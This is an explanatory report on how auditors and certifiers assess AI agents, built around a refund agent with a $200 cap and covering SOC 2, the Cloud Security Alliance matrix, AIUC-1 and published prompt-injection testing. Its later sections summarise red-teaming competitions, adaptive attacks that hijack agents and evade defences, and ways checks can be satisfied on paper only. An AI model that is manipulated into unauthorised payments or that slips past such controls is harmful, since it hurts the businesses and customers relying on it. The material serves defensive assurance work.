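A missed approval on a refund can't be corrected after payment, because the money has gone. Suppose a vendor's agent pays 4,000 refunds a day across all its customers, or 1.46 million a year, and one in a thousand skips a required approval. That would be 1,460 breaches a year. An auditor who picks 25 refunds at random has a 97.5% chance of seeing none of them (0.999 to the power of 25). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, she would need to examine about 3,000 refunds. The total number of refunds hardly affects this calculation. A small sample is therefore likely to miss rare breaches, even when the agent handles so many refunds that the breaches are numerous.

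The calculation also assumes that the breaches are spread evenly over the year, which they probably aren't. If the cap was off for three days around Christmas, an auditor who examined every refund from 25 randomly chosen days would miss all three days about 81% of the time. Customers who find a story that convinces the agent will tend to repeat it, so dozens of bad refunds might fall in a single week.

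When software enforces a control the same way every time, auditors often test it once or a few times and then rely on the company's controls over changes to the software. An auditor might therefore not sample refunds at all. This is sensible if the refund limit is in the tool's code, but not if it is in the prompt, because the model may not always follow it. An auditor who classed both as "automated" would test the prompt limit far too little.

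Refunds are entries in a database, so the auditor can search all 1.46 million for amounts over $200 that have no approval attached. This is better than a larger sample because it removes the sampling error, and for a simple numerical rule I see little reason to check only 25 refunds.

The search finds only the breaches its author thought to define, so it would miss ten refunds of $190 to one customer, or a $450 refund that a manager approved without reviewing it. A small sample is still useful for checking the manager's judgement. The auditor can pick 25 approved refunds, read the complaints and decide whether each refund should have been approved.

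An auditor can also check how often managers withhold approval. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, include an exception for human involvement that requires a reviewer to understand and evaluate the system's output and be able to change the decision. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026) predicts that regulators will check claims to this exception against override rates and reviewer training, and warns that a policy of meaningful review may not hold up if reviewers almost always agree with the tool.

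### Generic and reused evidence

Everything so far assumes that the records describe this particular company, but much of the language in control reports would fit any company. The accounting firm EY cites a control under which "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated", and suggests that such wording may no longer suffice now that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws. A reader cannot tell from this wording what the testers attacked, what they found or how long the repairs took. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be "the company monitors AI outputs and addresses anomalies", which is compatible with almost any level of care.

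Reusing an assessment for another purpose causes a related problem, as when a bank accepts a general security report as evidence about refunds. California requires large businesses that handle a lot of personal data to have an independent auditor assess 18 areas of their cybersecurity. McDermott Will & Schulte accept that earlier SOC 2 or ISO 27001 work helps a company prepare, but find that repurposed assessments often miss requirements such as auditor independence and testing based on evidence instead of management's assertions.

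Software that prepares companies for audits could make generic evidence more common, since one supplier may provide the policy templates and collect the records for hundreds of clients. This saves work, and a standard policy can be good if the company follows it. The auditor's independence is a more delicate issue, and the Journal of Accountancy has published guidance on the ethics risks that tool providers raise in SOC engagements. An auditor who accepts the tool's export without checking it against the underlying systems may have tested little more than the tool's output.

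### The criteria proposed for 2027

The AICPA opened a consultation on new trust services criteria in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would reorganise the criteria, merge those that overlap, drop some and add others. The draft also includes new points of focus on how companies govern AI and monitor their models, attacks that manipulate prompts or poison data, disclosure of which outputs come from AI, the handling of training data, and the risks of automated decisions. Umesh's summary does not mention agents by name, but prompt manipulation and automated decisions are both central to the refund agent's risks.

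Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier adoption allowed, so many customers will not see a report under them until 2028.

The AI additions would be points of focus, which describe what a company and its auditor should consider under a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing criteria, a company's controls need not address every point as long as they materially meet the criterion. If the AICPA keeps that approach, a vendor could consider prompt manipulation, conclude that its other controls cover the risk, and list no specific control against it. The auditor would need to accept that conclusion, and the new wording would at least give her a reason to ask about it.

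Suppose the vendor adds a control that requires its engineers to test every new release of the agent for prompt injection. The auditor samples the releases and checks that each has a test report and that somebody fixed the faults before launch. This shows that the testing routine operated, but whether the agent resists prompt injection depends on how good the tests were, and a routine of twenty weak attacks per release could pass the audit.

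In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). These could matter as much as the trust services criteria, because the description determines which system the auditor's opinion covers. If the description names the model, the tools and the agent's permissions, the retailer can compare it with what it has bought. The AICPA has also proposed changes to its general attestation standards. Separately, it has partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

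### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, already has criteria written for AI. Its AI Controls Matrix lists controls and comes with instructions for auditors that vary by a company's role. A model provider develops and trains the model, while an application provider builds the product that people use, as the vendor does in the refund example. This division lets each company answer for the controls it can change.

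Auditors check the control on security boundaries for agents differently for application providers and model providers. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the auditor verifies that the provider has defined, documented and approved the agent's roles, the actions it may take and the interfaces it can reach. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor first establishes whether the model supports agent-like behaviour, such as planning actions and calling other software, then evaluates its built-in safeguards, such as refusals, and reviews the documentation of its limits. The application provider is therefore responsible for a refund cap in code, while the model provider shares responsibility for the model's tendency to resist a manipulative customer.

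Several other steps for application providers would apply to the refund agent:

| Control | What the auditor does | Evidence she would obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based assessments | Verifies that significant changes lead to new or updated independent assessments | A record that someone reassessed the agent after the model changed |
| Input validation | Checks the technical defences against adversarial inputs and confirms that specialists attack the application periodically | Test reports, and what the provider did about them |
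| Output validation | Confirms that the attacks also target "excessive agency", meaning harmful autonomous actions | Reports of attempts to make the agent overpay |
| Deployment | Looks for logs that carry the version of the software in use | A way to match a bad refund to the version that paid it |

These questions are more specific than those in a general security audit, but much of the auditor's work is still checking that a process exists and reading other people's results. An auditor told to verify defences against particular threats might run her own attacks on the agent, but she could also reasonably just read the test report. Two audits under the same guidelines might therefore produce quite different evidence about the $200 limit.

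Under the model-provider guidelines, the auditor first obtains a complete inventory of the models developed or modified during the audit period. She checks it against training logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines, then takes a representative sample. The same procedure would help with agents, since an agent missing from the vendor's list cannot be selected.

Under the control on independent assessments, the alliance tells auditors of application providers to obtain existing reports, including SOC 2 reports, and check whether they covered AI-specific risks. This saves the vendor from answering the same questions repeatedly, but an auditor who relies on an earlier report inherits its limits. If the first auditor examined only the hosting and the second relied on that report for the agent's security, the vendor has two reports even though neither auditor tested the agent.

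The alliance also runs STAR for AI, which uses the matrix at two levels. At Level 1 a company assesses itself, and at Level 2 a third party with no stake in the answer audits it. A Level 1 answer is a statement, on the lowest rung of the ladder, although a detailed public answer gives customers something specific to hold the company to. A vendor that declares it has set boundaries for its agents might mean a cap enforced in code or a sentence in the prompt, and a customer would have to ask which. As with any other audit, the value of Level 2 for the refund limit depends chiefly on whether this agent was in scope and whether the assessor tested the limit or only read about it.

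### Continuous evidence

An annual audit of a system that changes weekly is out of date for most of the year. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing periodic reports with a continuous signal. The proposal is modelled on cybersecurity, where companies moved from occasional checklists to software that constantly monitors whether security controls are in place. The resulting picture is called a company's "posture".

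TAIP starts from an obligation and works down to evidence. For the refund agent, the claim might be that a person controls large payments. The company links this claim to a risk (overpayment), a policy (no refund over $200 without approval) and a control (the approval queue). It then links the control to data from the payment system and defines what counts as success. Software collects the data and converts them into a pass or a fail. Lupo and colleagues package these steps as a reusable "assurance object" that a company can apply to another agent or another country's rules. The results for single claims feed into results for systems, organisations and groups of organisations. A failed control can invalidate the claim above it, which is better than an average score that could hide one broken payment limit among ninety-nine passes.

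Lupo and colleagues mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. They broke the guardrails into claims, attached evidence to those claims and determined a posture. This shows that the method can be applied to a real product, but not whether systems with a good posture have fewer failures. They also built a benchmark for readiness to support continuous assurance, found a gap in thirteen existing frameworks, and rated their own framework, TAIP, at Level 4, or "posture-ready". Since they designed both the benchmark and the framework, the score mainly confirms that TAIP has the features they were looking for.

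Automated collection can strengthen evidence in one respect, its coverage. Software that compares every refund with its approval has no sampling error, and it can report the cap's disappearance at Christmas within the hour, whereas an auditor might find it by chance months later. The company also has less opportunity to tidy up its records before the auditor arrives.

In other cases, frequent checking only keeps the same evidence up to date. A program that reads the refund tool's settings every hour will produce 8,760 results a year. If they are all passes, the company has good evidence that the cap was switched on throughout, but none about whether a customer can get around it, because every check reads the same settings. The analogy with cybersecurity is weakest here. Software can read from the settings whether a storage folder is open to the public, but no setting records whether an agent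 will obey its prompt when a clever customer argues with it.

Much depends on who decides what counts as a pass. If the rule is that each large refund has an approval attached, a manager who approves 400 refunds at four seconds each will generate 400 passes. An outside auditor could help by testing the checks themselves. She might put a $500 refund through a test account without approval, then see whether the check records a failure and how long someone at the company takes to respond.

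## AIUC-1, which combines an audit with tests of the agent

In July 2025, AIUC published AIUC-1, a private standard that requires an outsider to test a company's agent by attacking it before the company can get a certificate. The vendor names the agent to be certified, an audit firm reviews the controls around it, and AIUC runs the attacks and issues the certificate. Compared with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate requires test results in addition to policies and records, and all of the evidence concerns one agent instead of a whole company.

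### What the standard contains

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the number of requirements can change. The 15 July 2026 release, which AIUC reprinted for the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Active requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one customer's data away from another; limiting what the agent can read |
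| Security | 10 | Detecting prompt injection; restricting the agent to authorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Blocking harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Preventing false statements; restricting the agent's use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures; approval of changes; logs |
| Society | 2 | Preventing misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements for the January 2026 version, because AIUC merged two requirements into others that quarter. In July, AIUC added two for agents that write code, which brought the total back to 51. A count of 51 can therefore refer to either the list before the merger or the July list.

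The revisions also change what a certificate covers. The January revision introduced controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). The second-quarter update dealt with agent permissions, third-party risk and the security of MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, according to *AIUC-1* on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev. The next revision was due on 15 October 2026. Frequent updates suit a fast-moving technology, but buyers need to know which release an auditor used. For example, a coding agent certified in May did not have to meet any separate requirement on leaked passwords.

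The standard lets vendors omit controls at two levels. Some requirements are entirely optional, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review, letting users pause or stop the agent, and quality management. Within each requirement, the standard also separates what a company should do, such as validating tool calls and capping transactions, from what it may do, such as requiring human approval of sensitive actions, keeping tamper-evident logs, and recording the agent's full chain of actions. Two certified agents could therefore differ on whether a person approves large payments.

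AIUC asked for more in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. It wanted staff to be able to pause an agent, tests showing that this intervention works, and records complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did. That advice concerned financial institutions, while AIUC-1 also has to fit low-risk agents, so some flexibility is reasonable. Still, a bank following AIUC's advice should check which options the vendor selected.

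The evidence falls into four categories: legal, technical, operational and third-party. A data policy in a customer contract would be legal evidence, the settings of an input filter technical evidence, and a record of who approved a new prompt operational evidence. Third-party evidence consists of outside tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, which accepts AIUC-1 certificates for its public registry, mentions an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

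### From scope to certificate

The vendor first settles what to certify. The agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context then determine which requirements apply.

Next, the vendor compares its existing controls with the requirements. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, recommends starting with this gap assessment. The vendor can then fix what is missing before anyone tests the agent. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should have fewer gaps to fix, since the two standards overlap on governance and data security.

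Auditors may help at this stage. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm in the scheme, lists "certification guidance" among its tasks, alongside collecting evidence and writing reports. Explaining the requirements would raise little concern, but advising the vendor on which controls to build would create the self-review problem identified in accountants' rules.

AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents. Six requirements call for tests by outside experts at least every three months:

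- attacks such as prompt injection, and attempts to talk the model out of its rules;
- harmful outputs, such as offensive content or dangerous advice;
- answers outside the agent's intended subject;
- further risks that the vendor has listed for this agent;
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact;
- tool calls, where the tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information.

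ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that the company's voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. A vendor might run far fewer on its own, but a reader would need the number of failures and the pass mark to infer anything about a failure rate.

The audit firm reviews the rest. Sensiba describes an examination of production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards and certification body, says its part, the Operational Controls Audit, covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The two firms may be doing the same work and emphasizing different parts of it. But if one auditor read the code and another read only the policies, only the first would know whether a payment cap runs outside the model.

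The auditor reports on the controls, while AIUC tests the agent, reviews the results and decides whether to issue the certificate. This arrangement is unusual, since under ISO/IEC 42001 the certifying body carries out the audit itself, and in a SOC 2 engagement the auditor signs the opinion.

Certificate holders include some audit firms and companies that supply them. KPMG announced that its American firm was the first of the Big Four with a certified AI capability. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents that help accountants carry out audits, obtained a certificate after an assessment by Schellman. Auditors can also use Fieldguide's platform for AIUC-1 audits of other companies.

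In Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors "can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". AIUC's filing two months later is a better guide for buyers. It says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

### Retests and changes in between

AIUC repeats its technical tests at least quarterly, while the auditor returns once a year. This is an advantage over schemes in which nobody outside the company tests the agent between annual audits. But Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to request evidence from the latest retest.

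An agent can also change the day after a retest and run for nearly three months before AIUC tests it again. The vendor's procedures are supposed to cover this gap. Under AIUC-1, the vendor defines which changes need approval, including switching to a new model, materially changing the main prompt, and adding or removing a guardrail. The vendor tests these changes internally before release, and a named person approves them.

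For other changes, the standard gives a 10% shift in evaluation performance as an example of what should trigger approval. That threshold is loose for security. If an update lowers the share of attacks an agent resists from 99% to 95%, the score falls by only four points, but attacks succeed five times as often. To catch this, a vendor would have to set a tighter limit for its security tests or measure the attacks that succeed instead of those that fail.

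### Who audits the auditors

AIUC accredits the audit firms itself. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and then had to pass a witness audit, in which the accreditor watches a firm carry out a real assessment. For this audit, Sensiba assessed Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

Watching auditors at work is sound practice, and accreditation bodies such as UKAS do the same. However, one assessment is a small sample, and the auditor knew that AIUC was observing. AIUC is also less detached than UKAS. It needs enough accredited firms to sell its certificates widely, which gives it some reason to approve candidates, and it also relies on those firms' work when deciding whether to certify. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other firms in the scheme.

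### The two requirements for coding agents

The requirements added in July 2026 show what evidence a requirement can call for. Coding agents, which write and edit software, often handle credentials such as passwords and access keys, and other people may later run their code. Requirement A008 covers leaked credentials, and B010 covers insecure generated code. Each lists three controls that a company should have. The first two columns of this table come from the standard, while the third gives illustrative tests of each control.

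| Expected control | Safeguards the standard gives as examples | A test that would challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| A008: detect credentials in what users type | Scan prompts for keys; warn the user or refuse to store them | Paste fake keys in several formats, then search the stored conversation for them |
| A008: keep secrets out of generated code | Instruct the model to refer to a secure store; scan files before saving them | Supply a password and ask for a quick script that uses it |
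| A008: store users' credentials securely | Encrypt them; limit access to one tool and session | Try to make the agent reveal a key meant for another tool |
| B010: avoid common web flaws | Build database queries so that a visitor's text cannot act as a command | Ask for twenty small web forms and attack each one |
| B010: write safe login and access code | Use vetted libraries; check permissions by default | Ask for a login page, then try to open another user's account |
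| B010: avoid risky dependencies | Confirm that suggested software packages exist; avoid abandoned or imitation packages | Ask for an obscure function and see whether the agent invents a package |

For the first control, the standard mentions two ways to find a key. Pattern matching looks for known formats, such as a prefix that one cloud company puts on all its keys. Entropy-based detection looks for strings that seem too random to be ordinary text. Pattern matching misses unfamiliar formats, and entropy-based detection may miss a weak password made of ordinary words, so an assessor should try both.

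The second control leaves vendors a wide choice. The standard's examples include a system prompt that tells the model to refer to a secret store, and a scanner that blocks a file containing a password before the agent saves it. It joins these examples with "or", so a vendor could argue that the prompt is enough. As with the refund limit, the scanner is stronger because it is enforced in code, although it finds only secrets it can recognise.

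Checking that a software package exists can also miss an attack. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and an attacker can register one of those names for a package containing malicious code, which would then pass the check. The standard's instruction to vendors to avoid imitation packages partly addresses this, but an auditor would have to ask how the vendor recognises them.

Neither requirement calls for an outside test. AIUC's quarterly attacks may still expose some of these faults, since they cover prompt injection and tool calls. The test of further risks could also cover insecure code, but only if the vendor has listed it as a risk for its agent. A vendor that forgot to list it would therefore face a lighter test than one that included it.

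### Which requirements documents can satisfy

Aguardic, a compliance software vendor, distinguishes requirements that software can enforce from those that depend only on having the right documents and processes. The July text allows a more specific distinction.

| Evidence needed | Requirements | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Documents can be enough | Policy on ownership of outputs; list of risks; failure plans; vendor reviews; processing locations; legal compliance | The company has made the decisions and written them down |
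| Evidence from the system | Limits on data access; tool-call checks; transaction caps; user privileges; activity logs | The control exists in the software, and the records show some of its operation |
| Internal test | Testing before release; simulated attacks on the agent's public interface | The control held against attempts that the vendor chose |
| Outside test | The six kinds of quarterly test | The agent resisted or failed attempts by someone else |

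Several requirements are less demanding than their names suggest. Under "Protect IP & trade secrets", a company is expected only to give users guidance on confidential information, such as telling employees not to paste trade secrets into the agent. Software that looks for secrets in the agent's answers is optional. A company can meet the main expectation under "Prevent IP violations" by documenting the protections that its model supplier offers, including a promise to cover legal costs.

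The two Society requirements cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the vendor should supply the model developer's test results on dangerous capabilities and on the measures against them. This is sensible, since few companies that sell customer-service agents could run a biological weapons evaluation. But the results may no longer apply if the vendor has trained the model further or given it tools that the developer's testers did not use. Blocking malicious requests within the vendor's own product is optional.

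Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the Safety and Society domains, and advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind both. He is largely right about Society, but his warning is too broad for Safety, where three of the twelve requirements call for quarterly outside tests and another calls for testing before release. If these four requirements apply to a vendor's agent, the vendor cannot meet them with a policy. The parts of Safety that depend on a list of risks are weaker, because AIUC tests against a list the vendor wrote.

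### The joint offering with the AICPA

The AICPA, which governs SOC 2, announced a partnership with AIUC on 19 October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

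A SOC 2 Type 2 report could help a buyer account for changes made between AIUC's tests. It can show whether the vendor followed its process for approving and recording changes in the months after AIUC's test attacks. If the vendor did, the buyer can rely on the change records to judge whether the test results still apply.

Combining a SOC 2 report with an AIUC-1 certificate works only if both cover the same system. A vendor might put its main hosting platform through SOC 2 while the certified agent runs on a newer one. The vendor also decides which SOC 2 categories to add to security and which optional AIUC-1 controls to select. A combination described as "comprehensive" could therefore be a narrow security report and a certificate for a single agent.

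Buyers should also ask whether the accountant's SOC 2 opinion in a joint report would cover AIUC's test results. If it did, the accountant would need enough evidence to support that opinion, which would be a significant check on AIUC. A report that only placed the certificate next to the SOC 2 opinion would save the buyer some paperwork but add no support for the test results.

The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established professional body, which it had lacked. But AIUC seems to have kept control of accreditation, since Sensiba still described it as the accrediting body two weeks after the announcement.

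### Zeltser's three objections

Zeltser regards AIUC-1 as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he objects that the scheme's structure limits how far buyers can rely on it.

First, vendors choose the scope. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A company could certify a coding agent that only suggests changes, then sell customers a version that can also run commands on their computers. AIUC does define an agent in its filing to the Financial Stability Board, and its scoping method ties the requirements to what the system can do. That makes it harder to leave out a tool within the chosen system, but the vendor still chooses the system. Zeltser recommends that buyers compare the certified tools, data flows and model versions with what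 they are buying.

His second objection is that vendors choose their auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says that promises of a "fast and easy" process have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC partly reduces this risk by requiring its own tests and reviewing the assessment materials before it certifies a vendor. But it sees mainly what the auditor has collected, so it may be unable to tell if the auditor accepted a screenshot when she should have read the code.

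The arrangement also depends on AIUC's own testing. If its scenarios omit a type of attack, the gap affects every certified agent. AIUC warns in general terms that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies especially to a scheme in which one company runs the technical tests on every agent.

The third objection, which Zeltser considers the most consequential, is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A stricter standard might put off customers, and a failed test could keep AIUC from issuing a certificate and selling insurance. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement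 that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

### AIUC's reply, and how to test it

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If a certified agent causes an insured loss, AIUC bears the loss directly. The rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to cover investors' losses when a highly rated bond failed.

How much it helps depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps, because companies that sell insurance often pass some or most of the risk to other insurers. In an invented example, AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a vendor, and the policy pays up to $5 million. A lenient test raises the chance of a full payout by two percentage points, which adds $100,000 to the expected loss. If AIUC bears all of that, the added loss exceeds what it earns from the sale. If it bears a tenth, the added loss is $10,000 and the sale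 still looks attractive. The other insurers would have reasons to object if they discovered the leniency.

AIUC's incentive to test carefully also depends on the terms of the insurance policy. ElevenLabs says that certification made insurance available for the agents its customers deploy. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million and argues that insurance prices will discipline companies faster than any framework document. He also tells executives to ask what the insurer has excluded, which partly undercuts his argument, because AIUC has no financial reason to test carefully for a harm that its policy does not cover. It also has little reason to worry about people who suffer a loss but cannot claim, such as customers whom an agent wrongly turns away. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC earns the fee without taking on any of the risk.

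Insurance claims data could settle much of this, but no public record yet seems to allow a comparison between certified agents and similar uncertified ones. The most useful figures would be the number and size of losses in each group under the same policy terms, adjusted for how many actions each agent takes and how much money it handles. AIUC would also need to disclose its share of the losses and the claims it rejected, since a low payout could reflect narrow cover.

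Even then, certified agents might cause fewer losses because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Comparing certified agents with one another would partly avoid this problem. If agents that barely passed AIUC's tests later caused more losses than those that passed easily, the tests would be measuring something relevant to risk. Buyers should give the scores little weight if they were unrelated to losses, even if AIUC ran many scenarios.

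Serious losses are probably rare, so it would take a long time to learn whether certified agents cause fewer of them. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones caused a serious claim each year, a study would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level. Near misses would accumulate faster. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions use a common classification for incidents and near misses, recording what failed and which control limited the loss. It could ask its certificate holders to do the same and publish the results next to their test scores, along with the number of agents it refused to certify.

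## What a passed test shows about a deployed agent

Until insurers have enough claims to compare, buyers have to judge an agent's controls largely by tests. Suppose a vendor sends its refund agent 5,000 requests that exceed $200 and lack a manager's approval, and the agent pays none of them. This is more direct evidence than any policy document provides. But the agent could still have a failure rate that a bank might find alarming, and the bank can use the test results to calculate how high that rate could be.

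### How much a clean run rules out

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, the chance that it breaks the rule on any one request. If the tests are independent, the agent passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which the agent would pass every test only 5% of the time, and to treat higher values as ruled out with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 50, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

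For 5,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 0.06%, which would mean 600 wrong payments in a million similar requests. At that rate, an attacker who could retry 1,000 times would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9994^1,000).

The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on browser agents running its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios count as 129 independent tests, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3%.

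The calculation depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the tests are independent. A vendor can produce 5,000 tests by wording 50 requests in 100 ways each, but if the agent handles all versions of a request alike, the upper bound on its failure rate is closer to 3/50, or 6%. Spreading tests over many risks also weakens the result for each risk. The 5,835 tests that ElevenLabs reported for its AIUC-1 certificate covered 14 categories, or about 417 per category, so even with no failures, the upper bound for a typical category would be about 0.7%.

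Repeated attacks aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and need many more attempts in others. The 45% figure is therefore not a forecast. An attacker who repeats a failed approach will probably succeed less often than that, and one who learns from each refusal may succeed more often.

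The second assumption is that the tests contain the same mix of requests as real use. This is reasonable for honest customers if the tester takes a random sample of last year's complaints. It does not hold for attackers, because they search for the requests on which the agent fails. An agent might fail on only one message in a million, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every day.

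### Competitions with prize money

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in *red-teaming*, the security industry's name for organised adversarial testing. The company Gray Swan AI ran the competition in March and April 2025, with the UK government's AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated deployments, with tools, memory and written policies. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and human experts could rule on appeals.

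Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Attacks through direct conversation succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, and attacks through content that the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. A refund agent that also opens documents from outsiders may face both kinds of attack.

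The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These rates overstate what an average attacker would achieve, since every selected attack had already worked on some model, though real attackers can also reuse attacks that have worked elsewhere.

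*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second competition, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 figures because the scenarios differed and attackers usually also had to conceal the attack from the user. Some conditions were easier than in real life, since participants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

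Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The number of faults found therefore depended partly on when the organisers ended the test.

### Attackers who adapt

Many security tests use a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker, such as a determined fraudster, adjusts each attempt based on how the agent responded to the last one.

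In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested how often attacks could hijack an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from an existing public test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks, and held others back for the final measurement. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

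Published defences have fared similarly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined 12 of them, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

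In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran an automated attacker on models of increasing strength against an agent using Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. When the attacker used any of three weaker models, the agent resisted all 150 attempts in every scenario. (A separate comparison in the paper gives 99.1% for one of these pairings.) Those results alone would have given an upper bound of 3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. When the attacker used Argon itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget of 320. The bound failed because the attacker changed, and running more scenarios with the weaker attackers wouldn't have corrected it.

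Those figures come from attacks whose goal was a harmless action unrelated to the task, so a model that complied might still have refused a request to steal money. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside the model. In a separate test with these protections on, their method succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, though that test used a different attacking model.

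Controls outside the model have done better in the few adaptive tests available. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such control, Progent, and found that the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper calls this result suggestive because it tried only one hand-written adaptive attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

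By the 3/n rule, that last result allows a failure rate of up to 0.02%. For a simple coded check, the rule is probably too pessimistic because an engineer can also read the code. If the refund tool rejects every amount over $200, an assessor can inspect the comparison, test amounts just below and above the limit, and look for other ways the agent could pay out money. If the limit is written in the prompt instead, her only evidence is the attempts to break it, which show how it held up against the attackers she used.

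### Deciding what counts as a pass

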